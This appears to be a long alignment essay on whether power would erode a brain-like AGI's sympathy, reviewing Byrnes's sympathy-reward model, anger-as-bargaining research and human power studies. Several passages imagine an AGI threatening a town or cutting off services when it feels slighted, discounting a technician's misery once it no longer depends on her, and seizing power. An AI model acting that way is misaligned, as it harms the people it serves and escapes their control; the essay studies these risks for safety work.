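Nobody deliberately gave present language models a drive for power, but two studies of how they behave in unequal roles are not good evidence about a brain-like AGI. Language models learn from human writing, which contains countless examples of people exploiting an advantage, and they can reproduce the pattern without having any such drive. A brain-like AGI would get its motives mainly from its reward function. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model draw money from a shared pool that partly refilled each round. In one version, a "king" moved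 last and could take everything that was left. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was on average 73% lower with a king than among equals, but a king can do more damage than an equal with the same motives. Two models behaved much the same when neutral labels replaced "king" and "peasant", so the word "king" wasn't responsible, but imitation of human behaviour still could be. Borah also had people label the written reasoning of six models as prosocial or individualistic. Leaders usually came out as less prosocial, although o3 was more prosocial as a leader than as a subordinate in two of the three unequal games. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher. The higher-status speakers were somewhat more persuasive,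 and their partners complied with their harmful requests somewhat more often, but the experiment did not measure whether the higher-status speakers cared less about anyone.

### Strength and entitlement

Another evolutionary theory explains bad behaviour by the powerful without a love of power. In *Formidability and the Logic of Human Anger* (2009), Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment. *Anger*, a summary from the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, which Tooby and Cosmides directed, gives an example. If I ruin your silk scarf by using it as a tourniquet to save my child's life, you will probably feel little or no anger. If I ruin it by wiping ketchup off my face because I can't be bothered to reach for a napkin, you probably will be angry. You lose the scarf either way, but using it as a napkin suggests that I hardly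 care about your welfare. On this theory, anger is a response to that inference. It leads you to threaten to harm me or stop helping me, which pushes me to give your welfare more weight in future.

Psychologists call the weight in question a welfare-tradeoff ratio, or WTR. *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form* defines it with an inequality. Person A will do something that benefits A by an amount b and costs you an amount c when

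b > WTR(A, you) × c

If the ratio is 1, A cares about your welfare as much as A's own. If it is 0.1, A will harm you to gain a benefit only a little over a tenth as large as the harm.

People have more bargaining power when they can do more harm or grant and withhold larger benefits. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides therefore predicted that such people would feel entitled to more consideration from others, get angry more readily and win more of their conflicts. They expected physical strength to matter most for men, because it once determined how much harm a man could do, and attractiveness to matter more for women. This idea fits egalitarian bands better than Yudkowsky's does, since a strong man could get his way in everyday quarrels even in a band without a chief.

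The researchers assessed men's strength using measures that included weight-lifting, flexed biceps size, and ratings by the men themselves and by others. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarises the results for American students. Men with greater upper-body strength were more prone to anger, had been in more fights, felt more entitled and reported more success in conflicts. They also thought more highly of aggression, both personal and political. Among women, attractiveness correlated with all of these except a history of fighting.

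If anger depends on the ability to fight, arm and chest strength should matter more than leg strength. Sell and colleagues tested this in the 2009 data by predicting men's anger from their performance on two weight machines. A one standard deviation increase in chest strength went with a 0.33 standard deviation increase in anger, compared with 0.02 for leg strength. This fits the prediction, but the chest result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The results are also correlational, and men who are quick to anger may be keener on lifting weights.

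*Anthropometric correlates of human anger* reports a later test, using a three-dimensional body scanner, in which two of three measures of anger in men correlated with several measures of muscularity. But most of the significant results appeared only after the researchers excluded 27 participants who were older than typical undergraduates, leaving 40 men and 51 women.

The evidence about what triggers anger is better. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology reports that its predictions held up in six societies, including the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* also replicated the ones it tested. So people seem to get angry when others undervalue them, but it is less certain that being stronger makes them expect to be valued more.

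Entitlement differs from a lack of regard for others, since someone can demand a great deal from his family and still love them. But Sell and colleagues suggest that ancestral men would have benefited from feeling more entitled, and being more willing to impose on others, the better they could fight. A man who becomes more willing to impose on weaker people as he gets stronger is giving their welfare less weight, at least in his decisions. That would be corruption by power even if he didn't enjoy ruling anyone.

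### The same system in an overwhelmingly strong AGI

If engineers copied this system into an AGI and gave it an accurate estimate of how much it could help or harm people, the AGI might, while still weak, expect a technician to count its welfare half as much as her own. Suppose she wants an hour of computing time that is worth 10 units to each of them. She can take it without offending the AGI, because her gain of 10 is more than half of the AGI's loss (0.5 × 10 = 5).

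Now suppose that the AGI runs the power grid and expects a ratio of 100. The technician would need a benefit of more than 1,000 units to justify taking the same hour. The numbers are invented, but an AGI that expected such a high ratio could take ordinary behaviour as an insult. If a town kept a river for fishing when the AGI wanted the water for cooling, the AGI would take that as contempt. Its anger would lead it to threaten the town or cut off services, and the town would have no way to bargain.

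We can't tell from human data whether the expected ratio would keep rising like this, because the students in these studies differed far less in strength than an AGI would differ from a person, and the effect may level off. The answer also depends on what the system uses to measure strength. In men, the relevant cues may be largely bodily, such as the size of their own muscles. The built-in part of a brain-like AGI would have no concept of a power grid, so it would need a learned predictor that counts control of the grid as strength. Engineers might never train such a predictor, or one might form without their intending it.

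Greater intelligence might not help. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology notes that stronger men were more in favour of military force, even though their own strength makes no difference in a modern war. UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes* describes the bargaining system as nonconscious, which would explain why it doesn't follow a person's considered judgement. Sell and colleagues similarly found that action stars were more inclined than other Hollywood actors to believe in the usefulness of war, though men with that outlook may also be more attracted to action films. If the system is this insensitive to reasoning, an AGI could understand that its resentment was excessive and still feel it.

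### Emulations and designed AGIs

If humans have circuits for loving power and for entitlement, an emulation would have them too. Yudkowsky's reassurance about AI therefore doesn't apply to it, and the original person's sincere good intentions would be poor evidence of how the copy would behave in power. Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the temptation, as he did and as George Washington did by declining to become a king. But he warns that someone who has resisted once should look for ways to avoid holding unchecked power, rather than conclude that they would make a safe ruler. An emulation in charge of a civilisation might have to resist the temptation for centuries.

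Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, compares human and AI rulers in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025). He argues that selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous during human evolution and still are in people's lives, while developers can choose what to reward in an AI and monitor it much more closely. But he also says that an AI that seized power would have broken its developers' constraints, a sign that its training had gone badly wrong. He is asking which would rule better, and a human could be worse even if power changed neither. Part of his optimism about AI also comes from how considerate today's language models are, which, like the role experiments, is weak evidence about a brain-like AGI. A brain emulation would belong with the humans in his comparison.

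Yudkowsky's conclusion is correct for an AGI with no social drives, but it isn't comforting, because such an AGI would have no regard for people to lose. The Friendly AI he had in mind would care about people because its designers had found some way to make that its goal, much as on Byrnes's "controlled AGI" path. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to think that power wouldn't bring out a hidden human vice in such an AI, but it doesn't help anyone build one.

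His conclusion only partly applies to an AGI whose designers select its social drives. If they knew which circuits were responsible, they could leave out a love of power and the innate drive to feel feared that Byrnes suspects humans have. Entitlement may be harder to separate from drives they want to keep. An AGI that enjoys approval must be sensitive in some way to how much people value it, which the anger system also tracks. The designers would have to preserve that sensitivity without letting the AGI expect more as it grew stronger.

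An AGI could also learn to like power without anyone building in that desire. If people praised it more whenever it took on more responsibility, it could come to like being in control, just as people come to like money, which no innate drive rewards directly. How much harm this did would depend on how strongly the AGI still felt for the people it controlled.

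## How sympathy could arise in a brain-like AGI, and how it fails

Byrnes calls the signal that would make an AGI feel for people "Sympathy Reward". It rewards the AGI when someone it regards as a friend seems to feel good, and punishes it when that person seems to feel bad. Programmers can't create this signal by writing "people's happiness is good" into the reward function, because the built-in part of a brain-like system has no concept of people or happiness. Evolution must have got around this problem, and Byrnes proposes how in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

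### From noticing a person to feeling for them

Suppose Zoe, a colleague, walks in looking exhausted. Byrnes thinks the brainstem contains crude detectors for things such as faces, human walking and voices. They respond to simple patterns and make mistakes, much as a built-in spider detector would also respond to a centipede. When one of them responds to Zoe, it turns on a person-detection flag, a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a fellow person". Byrnes calls it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of the same species. At the same moment, your eyes and attention turn to Zoe.

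Normally the cortex's model of how one feels has to match the signals coming from one's body. The flag then shuts out those signals for a fraction of a second, and the model settles into whatever feeling best fits the rest of one's thoughts, which is exhaustion because those thoughts are about Zoe.

The built-in part of the brain still can't use this, because patterns of activity in the cortex have no labels. One of the learned predictors supplies the label. Over the years it has learned which patterns go with one's own displeasure, and it responds to the similar pattern that seeing Zoe produces. So the built-in part receives a displeasure signal while the person-detection flag is on, and that combination indicates that the displeasure is someone else's.

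The predictor has to stop learning at such moments. Otherwise it would soon learn that Zoe's exhaustion isn't followed by any discomfort of your own, and it would stop responding to her. On Byrnes's account, it learns only while you are attending to your own body.

The friend-or-enemy parameter then determines whether one feels bad or good about Zoe's displeasure. Phasic arousal, a brief jump in bodily alertness on recognising her, reflects how much is at stake with her and sets the strength of the reaction. The result is a reward or a punishment, and the brain learns from it as it would from a good meal or a stubbed toe.

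This circuit responds only to what other people seem to feel. We can work out whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing, but the hypothalamus would not respond to the answer. If Byrnes is right, the experiments in which people drew a letter on their foreheads tested the ability to work out what others see, which sympathy hardly depends on.

### The circuit as a product

The circuit can be summarised as four terms multiplied together:

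Sympathy Reward = person-detection flag × friend-or-enemy parameter × phasic arousal × apparent feeling

The flag is 1 when on and 0 when off. The friend-or-enemy parameter is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Arousal is never negative, and apparent feeling is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. This product simplifies Byrnes's diagrams, which show signals and gates rather than an equation. It also doesn't capture his view that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

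Byrnes gives the example of a neighbour and a boss. He feels warmly towards both but reacts more strongly to the boss's feelings, because more depends on them.

| Situation | Flag | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Apparent feeling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour looks miserable | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| The boss looks equally miserable | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | −4 | −6 |
| The boss looks miserable after a bitter quarrel | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | −4 | +6 |
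| The neighbour is miserable but doesn't register as a person | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

The neighbour would have to be three times as miserable as the boss to cause the same distress. If the flag stays off, no amount of misery has any effect. After the quarrel, the boss's misery becomes pleasant. Byrnes treats this as a separate reward, Schadenfreude Reward, which is part of the spite he would leave out of an AGI. When the other person is thinking about you, the same circuit also produces Approval Reward, the source of pride and the wish for approval.

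Byrnes is unsure how the brain sets the friend-or-enemy parameter. He suspects that many innate circuits contribute, and that one of them works by association, so that someone who feeds us when we are hungry starts to seem like a friend. Arousal may rise automatically around a tall person, who could win a fight, and also around someone we have learned can greatly affect our lives. Both the friend-or-enemy parameter and arousal would then depend partly on what the other person can do for us or to us, so power might change them.

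### Why the reward has to keep coming

Byrnes distinguishes rewards, which are momentary signals, from desires. A desire is a learned idea, such as Zoe getting some rest, that seems good because reward has followed it in the past. The brain keeps updating its desires, so a desire that no longer leads to reward will fade. A wish for Zoe to be well therefore lasts only if her being well, or the thought of it, keeps producing reward.

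Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy can arise from the way brains learn to predict reward, without a special circuit. A brain can't try every situation, so it estimates how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Other people's pain resembles one's own, and it would be wasteful to store every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others. The brain therefore applies some of its estimate for its own pain to other people's pain, which then seems bad too. If this is right, an AGI with a similar design might acquire some empathy without anyone building it in.

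Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that such spillover wouldn't last. A child who loves tofu may expect to enjoy feta because the two look alike, but after one bite the resemblance stops mattering. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the sight doesn't provide the touch, so the enjoyment soon disappears. One of the essay's readers adds that we don't simply copy the feelings we imagine in others. For example, this reader chuckles when imagining an opponent's dismay after beating them in a game at the last minute.

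Millidge cites evidence that empathy is widespread and comes early. Rats will forgo food if pressing the lever for it shocks another rat. In a brain-recording study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, both groups at first responded to people on either side, then suppressed the response to the other side. We would expect this sequence if empathy arises by default and hostility has to suppress it, but also if a friend-or-enemy parameter took a moment to act. A built-in circuit could also explain the rats' behavior.

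Matthew Barnett, commenting on Byrnes's essay, suggests another way for kindness to last. Where violence and theft seldom benefit those who commit them, people learn to avoid them and come to regard them as wrong, so they don't start stealing as soon as they get an opportunity. Byrnes objects that wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are usually useful too, yet nobody treats either as a moral principle. Barnett agrees that only some useful habits become principles, and suggests that the ones that do are those people learn in moral terms. He also expects moral principles to change eventually when circumstances do, which is not reassuring about an AGI whose circumstances would change enormously.

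The AGI in the earlier example starts out depending on laboratory staff for electricity. If it is kind to them only because they keep it running, it has no reason to remain kind once it runs its own power stations, and on Byrnes's account it would soon unlearn the habit. Sympathy Reward would give it a different reason, because a technician's good mood would be rewarding even if she had nothing to offer.

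The reward also has to arrive when the technician is out of sight. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders as an example. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, people could stop the punishment by closing their eyes. Learned predictors prevent this, because just thinking that a spider is nearby can bring a real punishment. The person-detection flag works the same way, so news of a friend's illness hurts even when the friend is abroad.

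According to Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the brain doesn't gradually learn that absent people don't matter, because the predictor behind the flag learns only while the innate detectors are responding to an actual person. At other times, it still responds to thoughts of people but doesn't update. Byrnes imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens, with nobody ever finding out. He says he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is as real a displeasure as stubbing a toe.

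That is one man's introspection about an imaginary case. A reader points out that for most of history people lived among slaves, saw them suffer, and felt no compassion.

### Five ways sympathy fails to trigger

Byrnes doesn't claim sympathy is reliable. *Social drives 1* lists five ways it can fail, each affecting some part of the product.

Sympathy fails most simply when the AGI doesn't think about the other person. An AGI that schedules lorries through the night may never think about the people trying to sleep near the road. Their lost sleep then doesn't affect its reward, even if it would care about them a great deal once it thought of them.

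People can also think about someone without seeing them as a person. They may concentrate on a deformity instead of the face, or think of the other as an automaton that doesn't really want anything. The flag then stays off, so the product is zero. If an AGI's detectors responded to faces and voices but it knew most people only as database entries, it could easily have this problem, and could count the sick accurately without feeling anything about any of them.

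Seeing someone as an enemy reverses sympathy, making their suffering welcome. Leaving spite out of an AGI would prevent it from enjoying an enemy's pain, but wouldn't by itself make it care about that pain.

Someone who seems unimportant causes little arousal, so sympathy for them shrinks in proportion but doesn't vanish, as with the neighbour in the example. This failure may be hard to notice from outside, because an AGI with a little sympathy would still help people whenever helping required little sacrifice.

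Finally, sympathy can fail because one wrongly believes that the other person is fine. The circuit responds to what the other person appears to feel, so a patient who hides his pain gets no sympathy for it. Great intelligence should help most with this failure, because a mind that understands people well is harder to fool. It would help less with the other failures, which can occur without any false belief.

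These five failures could explain the indifference of slave owners, but because they could be used after the fact to explain almost any absence of sympathy, the historical record doesn't test Byrnes's model very well.

Sympathy can also trigger when it shouldn't. Byrnes's light-hearted example is concern for the welfare of teddy bears, and his serious one is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. An AGI that made this mistake could divert resources from people to toys. Even sympathy for the right beings could have terrible results. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that an AGI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, since they would seem to feel wonderful. He relies on Approval Reward to make an AGI respect what people want as well as how they feel.

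### The motive to look away

For a sympathetic person, seeing a friend suffer is a punishment, which they can end by relieving the suffering or by making their sympathy stop. Any of the five failures will stop sympathy. The easiest is to look away and think about something else. With a little more effort, the person can decide that the friend brought it on himself, isn't important, or is coping well. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things without quite meaning to, because thoughts that bring relief are rewarding.

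Sympathy can give an AGI a reason to avoid checking whether people are fine, which makes intelligence less of a safeguard against wrongly believing that they are. An AGI that found reports from a famine painful might stop reading them, and then its ability to understand them wouldn't help.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. One reason they do, he suggests, is that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, which he attributes to Approval Reward. Anxiety can also keep a painful subject in mind when people would rather not think about it, and love and a general liking for company draw people together. A designer who copied only Sympathy Reward into an AGI would give it the motive to look away without the influences that counteract it in humans.

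The same reasoning predicts that people should go out of their way to imagine happy beings, to share their happiness. Byrnes says he struggles to think of examples. Stories about characters who are contented throughout are not very popular. He suggests the effect is small, but if rewards steer people's attention as strongly as his account requires, it is odd that this reward doesn't steer it more.

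Psychologists who study motivated empathy offer a different explanation for looking away. They think people weigh the benefits of sharing someone's feelings against the drawbacks, one of which is mental effort. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in 11 studies with 1,204 participants. In the first, 56 people each chose between two decks of cards forty times. Either choice brought up a photograph of a child refugee. After choosing the deck marked "Describe", they wrote a sentence about the child's age and gender. After choosing "Feel", they tried to feel what the child was feeling and wrote a sentence about that. Nobody asked them for money or help, and they had to wait at least ten seconds before submitting either answer, so they couldn't save time by writing a quick description.

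Across the studies, participants chose to describe rather than feel in about 70% of trials. They rated feeling as more effortful and unpleasant, and thought they were worse at it. When Cameron and colleagues made participants more confident in their ability to empathise, the avoidance disappeared. *Motivational effects on empathic choices* reports the same avoidance in seven experiments with 1,348 participants.

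A dislike of other people's pain could explain why participants avoided feeling what refugee children felt, but effort seems to matter too. In *Are observers differentially motivated to empathize with stigmatized targets?*, Vanbeneden, Woltin and Yzerbyt used photographs of both happy and unhappy faces. Participants again preferred describing the face to feeling what the person felt, and whether the emotion was pleasant made no consistent difference. If they had mainly wanted to avoid sharing pain, they should have been keener to share joy. The evidence on effort isn't entirely consistent, because in one of the experiments participants avoided feeling even though they didn't rate it as harder than describing.

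Vanbeneden and colleagues expected people to avoid empathy most with stigmatised groups, such as drug addicts and welfare recipients. They didn't find this, and in one experiment participants were slightly more willing to empathise with these groups than with others. This doesn't fit the idea that people readily switch off sympathy for anyone they look down on. But participants may have wanted to seem unprejudiced. They also had little to gain from treating a drug addict as less than a person, since nobody was going to ask them for anything.

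If people avoid empathy because it is hard work, an AGI with spare computing power might not need to avoid it. If they avoid it because sympathy hurts, more computing power won't help, and designers can't simply remove the hurt, because it also makes the AGI want to relieve suffering.

### How much of the model is conjecture

Byrnes says his confidence falls as his account proceeds. He is sure that brains have innate detectors for members of their own species, since almost all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else. He is also sure of the learned predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the brief shutting out of bodily feelings. He calls the specific social drives he builds from these parts, including the circuit for sympathy, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

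Nobody has identified the neurons that would set the friend-or-enemy parameter. Byrnes expects two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those he says the hypothalamus has for hunger and fullness. He guesses that they are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. He doesn't know exactly where the person-detection flag is either. Arousal has a better-established location, the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. This is evidence for a fast arousal signal, but not for its role in sympathy.

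Animal experiments are suggestive at best. Rats will release a trapped rat, but only if they feel friendly towards it, which is what a friend-or-enemy parameter would produce. Byrnes himself points out that a simpler mechanism might be enough to explain this, such as contented rats making a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding.

A reader of *Social drives 1* raised awkward cases, including compassion for a wounded enemy and envy of a friend's success. Byrnes answered that we can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, depending on what we are attending to. He described envy as frustration at seeing something we want and can't have, rather than a social drive. The reader found each answer sensible, but couldn't tell whether they came from one consistent model or were plausible additions. As a test, the reader suggested recording people's brow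 and cheek muscles while prompting them to admire and condemn the same person in quick succession. Byrnes doubted that such experiments would settle much, because he could easily explain either result. He is probably right, but this also means that the model makes few predictions that psychologists can check. He puts more hope in tracing the connections of the brainstem's face detector, or in mapping the wiring of a whole brain.

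An engineer could build the circuit into an AGI even if the brain has nothing like it. The main drawback would be that human experience was a poorer guide to how the AGI would behave. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says the AGI would need detectors for faces and voices, which standard machine learning could supply, and a small reward for paying attention to people, which would give the circuit input. Getting the AGI's reward function to recognise human emotions is harder. The AGI could have human-like emotions and learn to recognise them in others, as Byrnes thinks people do. Or it could watch many videos of people, and programmers could then search its world model for the concepts it had formed and label them.

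Byrnes tentatively prefers the labels but sees a problem with them. If the AGI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant, perhaps because of technology it has invented. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will still change, and what it learned earlier may no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and has not found a way to avoid them.

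## Less need, and less room, to attend to people

On Byrnes's account, an AGI would feel nothing for people it never thought about, and little for people who seemed unimportant to it. If it gained power, more people could fall into each group.

A manager whose own success doesn't depend on the office cleaner has little reason to find out how he is. Another manager, in charge of four hundred cleaners, couldn't keep track of them all however much she wanted to. Both managers end up ignoring cleaners, so the two causes are easy to confuse. But an assistant who kept notes on every cleaner would help only the second manager.

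### Fiske's account and social distance theory

In *Controlling other people*, Susan Fiske (1993) used both causes to help explain why powerful people stereotype their subordinates, or judge them by the group they belong to. The powerful don't need to pay attention to their subordinates, because what happens to the powerful doesn't depend on them. They also can't, because too many things compete for their attention. Fiske added that people with a strong need for dominance may not want to pay attention, but that is a matter of personality, and such people may be more likely to seek power in the first place.

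Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, explain the reasoning behind Fiske's account before they criticise it. An employee usually has one boss, who decides the employee's pay and assignments. The boss has many employees, and none of them decides the boss's pay or assignments. An employee can therefore gain a lot by studying one person closely, while a boss who studied every employee as closely would have far more work and gain less from each. A promotion usually brings both more subordinates and less dependence on each of them, so observing people who get promoted can't show which change made them less attentive.

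Magee and Smith's social distance theory relies only on a difference in dependence, so it would apply even to a manager with a single subordinate and plenty of time. *Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads* (Balzarotti, Cesana and colleagues, 2020) summarises the reasoning. Two people who depend on each other equally both want to get on, and both expect some closeness. If one depends less on the other, that person has less reason to seek closeness and expects the other to make the effort, and so feels more distant. Magee and Smith therefore predict that powerful people will respond less to what others think and feel, and will think more abstractly. A hospital director might think about staffing levels where a ward sister thinks about Maria, who has worked three nights in a row.

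The evidence on whether powerful people feel more distant from others is mixed. Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness* describes research by Rutter and colleagues in which people who felt more powerful in daily life also felt closer to others, the opposite of what social distance theory predicts. But the participants were internet volunteers rating their own lives, and people can feel close to others without being much concerned about them. *It's Lonely at the Bottom (Too)* (2019) links a lack of power at work to feeling less close to others and helping them less. If powerlessness also makes people distant, an experiment that compares only the powerful with the powerless may miss a change that affects both, so it needs a third group of people with equal power.

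Balzarotti and colleagues included such a group when they put 88 people into same-sex pairs to solve problems together. Some pairs consisted of a manager and a subordinate, chosen at random, and others of two equals. In half of the conditions, the researchers secretly told one member of each pair to hide their feelings, and in the unequal pairs this was always the subordinate. Social distance theory implies that managers pay less attention to other people's feelings, so the researchers expected a partner's concealment to affect managers less than equals. But managers whose subordinates hid their feelings enjoyed the work less, felt less rapport and behaved less warmly than other managers did. The researchers concluded that concealment seemed to harm unequal pairs more than equal ones. The managers evidently noticed that something was missing, at least when they worked with only one person.

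### What powerholders notice and remember

Goodwin, Gubin and colleagues (2000), in *Power Can Bias Impression Processes*, distinguished two ways powerful people might stereotype others. They might do it by default, overlooking details that don't fit the stereotype because they don't depend on the person, or by design, looking harder for details that do fit because they are in control. In the first experiment, participants judging internship applicants paid more attention to stereotypical details when they had power over the decision, which suggests stereotyping by design. But the experiment varied only how much control participants had, not how much they depended on the applicants, so it doesn't test whether people stop paying attention to those they don't need.

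Overbeck and Park describe one of these designs, in which powerful participants had 30% of the say in hiring high-school students as interns and the others had none. Everyone read the applicants' files, two of which contained details that fitted a stereotype of Hispanic people. The researchers timed how long participants spent on each kind of detail. Overbeck and Park object that reading times are ambiguous, because someone who spends longer on a detail doesn't necessarily remember it or accept it. In another of Goodwin's experiments, participants without power based their liking for people almost entirely on individual traits, while participants with power gave equal weight to traits and social category. The category was the person's college major, and judging people by their major is very different from the prejudices that make stereotyping harmful.

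Overbeck and Park tested more directly whether powerful people know their subordinates as individuals. In their first experiment, 82 students spent over an hour exchanging e-mails in the role of either a professor or a student. Professors decided what to do about requests, while students made requests and waited for the answer. Participants believed they were writing to four other participants, but the researchers had written all the replies in advance. Each participant received three e-mails from each correspondent. One correspondent was always irresponsible, one rigid, one competent and one unintelligent. Every e-mail contained one relevant fact and one irrelevant one. For instance, a student who had started an assignment too late asked for a meeting and mentioned that he used to play on the amateur golf circuit.

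The facts and personalities were the same in both roles, so the researchers could compare how well professors and students remembered who had said what and told their correspondents apart. The professors did better in this experiment and in a second one. In a third, the researchers added a task that directed the professors' sense of responsibility towards the organisation instead of the people in it, which could remove their advantage.

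The professors didn't depend on the students for anything, so if people attend only to those they depend on, the professors should have remembered less. But they had to read each request carefully to decide well on it, while the participants playing students could use what they learned only to word the next request. Attention seems to have depended on what the job required. Similarly, an AGI that ran a clinic would have to know each patient, whether or not it depended on them, while an AGI that ran a power grid would need only totals.

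Overbeck and Park argue that human power always comes with obligations of this kind. A chief executive who neglects the role may lose the confidence of the staff or the board, and even a despot depends on people willing to protect him. Their argument is reassuring about managers, but much less so about an AGI that maintains its own hardware and defends itself with its own machines, since it might be the first powerholder in history that doesn't depend on people for protection.

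Insecurity can also make powerful people more attentive. *Power and Social Information Processing* (Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese) cites an experiment in which people who held power illegitimately recognised anger in others faster than legitimate powerholders did, presumably because they had more reason to worry about losing their position. This supports the idea that people pay attention to others when they need to, but a ruler who watches his subjects for signs of revolt isn't showing concern for them.

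### Noticing distress without sharing it

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, studied how people react to real suffering. They paired 118 undergraduates with strangers of the same sex. Before they talked, the students rated how powerful they generally felt, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". Each pair then took turns describing, for about five minutes each, something from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. After each story, both rated their own distress, and the listener also rated their compassion and guessed how distressed the speaker had been.

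Listeners who felt less powerful were more distressed, and more compassionate, the more distressed the speaker was. Van Kleef and colleagues express this as a slope, which is zero if the listener's feelings don't change with the speaker's distress. For listeners who felt less powerful, the slope was 0.36 for distress and 0.31 for compassion. For those who felt more powerful, the slopes were −0.02 and −0.19, neither significantly different from zero. Independent raters judged that the listeners who felt more powerful had heard slightly more intense stories, so milder stories don't explain the difference.

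The researchers considered three explanations. Powerful listeners were in a better mood to begin with, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. They might have failed to notice the speaker's distress, but both groups were about equally poor at judging it. The correlation between listeners' guesses and the speaker's own rating was 0.22 for powerful listeners and 0.24 for the others. The best-fitting explanation was that powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the speaker. Once the researchers took this into account, the less powerful listeners' feelings no longer rose with the speaker's distress.

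But the listeners said how much they wanted to befriend the speaker only after the conversations. Being moved by a stranger's story may make someone want to befriend the stranger, so the lack of interest could be a result of feeling little rather than its cause. The researchers also measured how powerful people felt rather than assigning power at random, so some other difference between the two kinds of listener could be responsible. And the two strangers had no power over each other, so the experiment shows how people who feel powerful in general react to someone they have just met, but not what happens when one person depends on another.

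The study does show that ordinary people can notice suffering without being moved by it. The listeners' heart rhythms suggest one way this could happen. As the speaker's distress rose, powerful listeners showed more of a pattern that accompanies calming oneself. Van Kleef and colleagues think these listeners were suppressing an emotional reaction. But the same pattern occurs when people are simply relaxed, so they may have had little reaction to suppress. The difference would matter in an AGI. If it was suppressing its sympathy, something might bring that sympathy back, but this couldn't happen if the story had stopped producing any.

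### When an AGI no longer needs people

In Byrnes's model, dependence can influence sympathy in two places. One is phasic arousal, which partly reflects whether the other person can affect one's life. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes his nine-year-old, who craves his parents' laughter and admiration but hardly cared about being idolised by a four-year-old, whose opinion had no consequences for him.

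The other is the friend-or-enemy parameter. Byrnes suspects it moves towards "friend" when thinking of someone goes along with something good. He adds in *Social drives 1* that we learn from experience to treat people as friends if they would want to help when we told them about a problem. An AGI whose problems were all beyond human help would stop having such experiences.

Suppose an AGI in a laboratory depends on a technician to keep it running, and she is miserable. The numbers below are invented, and the person-detection flag is on in every row, so the result is the product of the other three terms.

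| Situation | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Apparent feeling | Sympathy Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI needs the technician | 0.8 | 2 | −4 | −6.4 |
| It no longer needs her, and both values fall | 0.2 | 0.5 | −4 | −0.4 |
| It no longer needs her, but only arousal falls | 0.8 | 0.5 | −4 | −1.6 |
| It no longer needs her, but only the friend value falls | 0.2 | 2 | −4 | −1.6 |

The circuit multiplies the two values, so if both fall to a quarter of what they were, sympathy falls to a sixteenth. Suppose the AGI wants to carry out a project that would give it 2 units of reward and make the technician this miserable. While it needs her, the project would leave it 4.4 units worse off, so it doesn't go ahead. In each of the other three rows, the project would leave it better off. The AGI still knows that she is a person and exactly how miserable she will be, and it hasn't started to dislike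 her.

The example assumes that arousal and friendliness come mostly from usefulness, and in people they clearly don't. Parents are devoted to babies who can do nothing for them. Byrnes thinks love has its own circuits and being looked in the eye raises arousal no matter who is looking. If such influences kept the friend value at 0.8 and arousal at 1, the technician's misery would produce a punishment of 3.2, enough to stop the project. An AGI with only the selected drives might lack some of these influences. If a designer copied the sympathy circuit but not the circuits for love, the AGI's kindness would depend more on usefulness than a human's does.

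Even a fixed minimum would protect people only against limited temptations. The AGI in the table would have made the technician miserable for a project worth 7 units, even with all its early sympathy. A more capable AGI can take on larger projects, so it would face such temptations more often. That could harm people as much as a loss of sympathy would, but it wouldn't be corruption by power, because the AGI would care about them as much as before.

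The example also assumes that liking someone doesn't sustain itself. But an AGI with Sympathy Reward enjoys the technician's happiness, so when she is happy, thinking of her is pleasant, and on Byrnes's guess this keeps her on the friendly side. A simple model, again with invented numbers, gives an idea of how far this could go:

next friend value = outside support + k × present friend value

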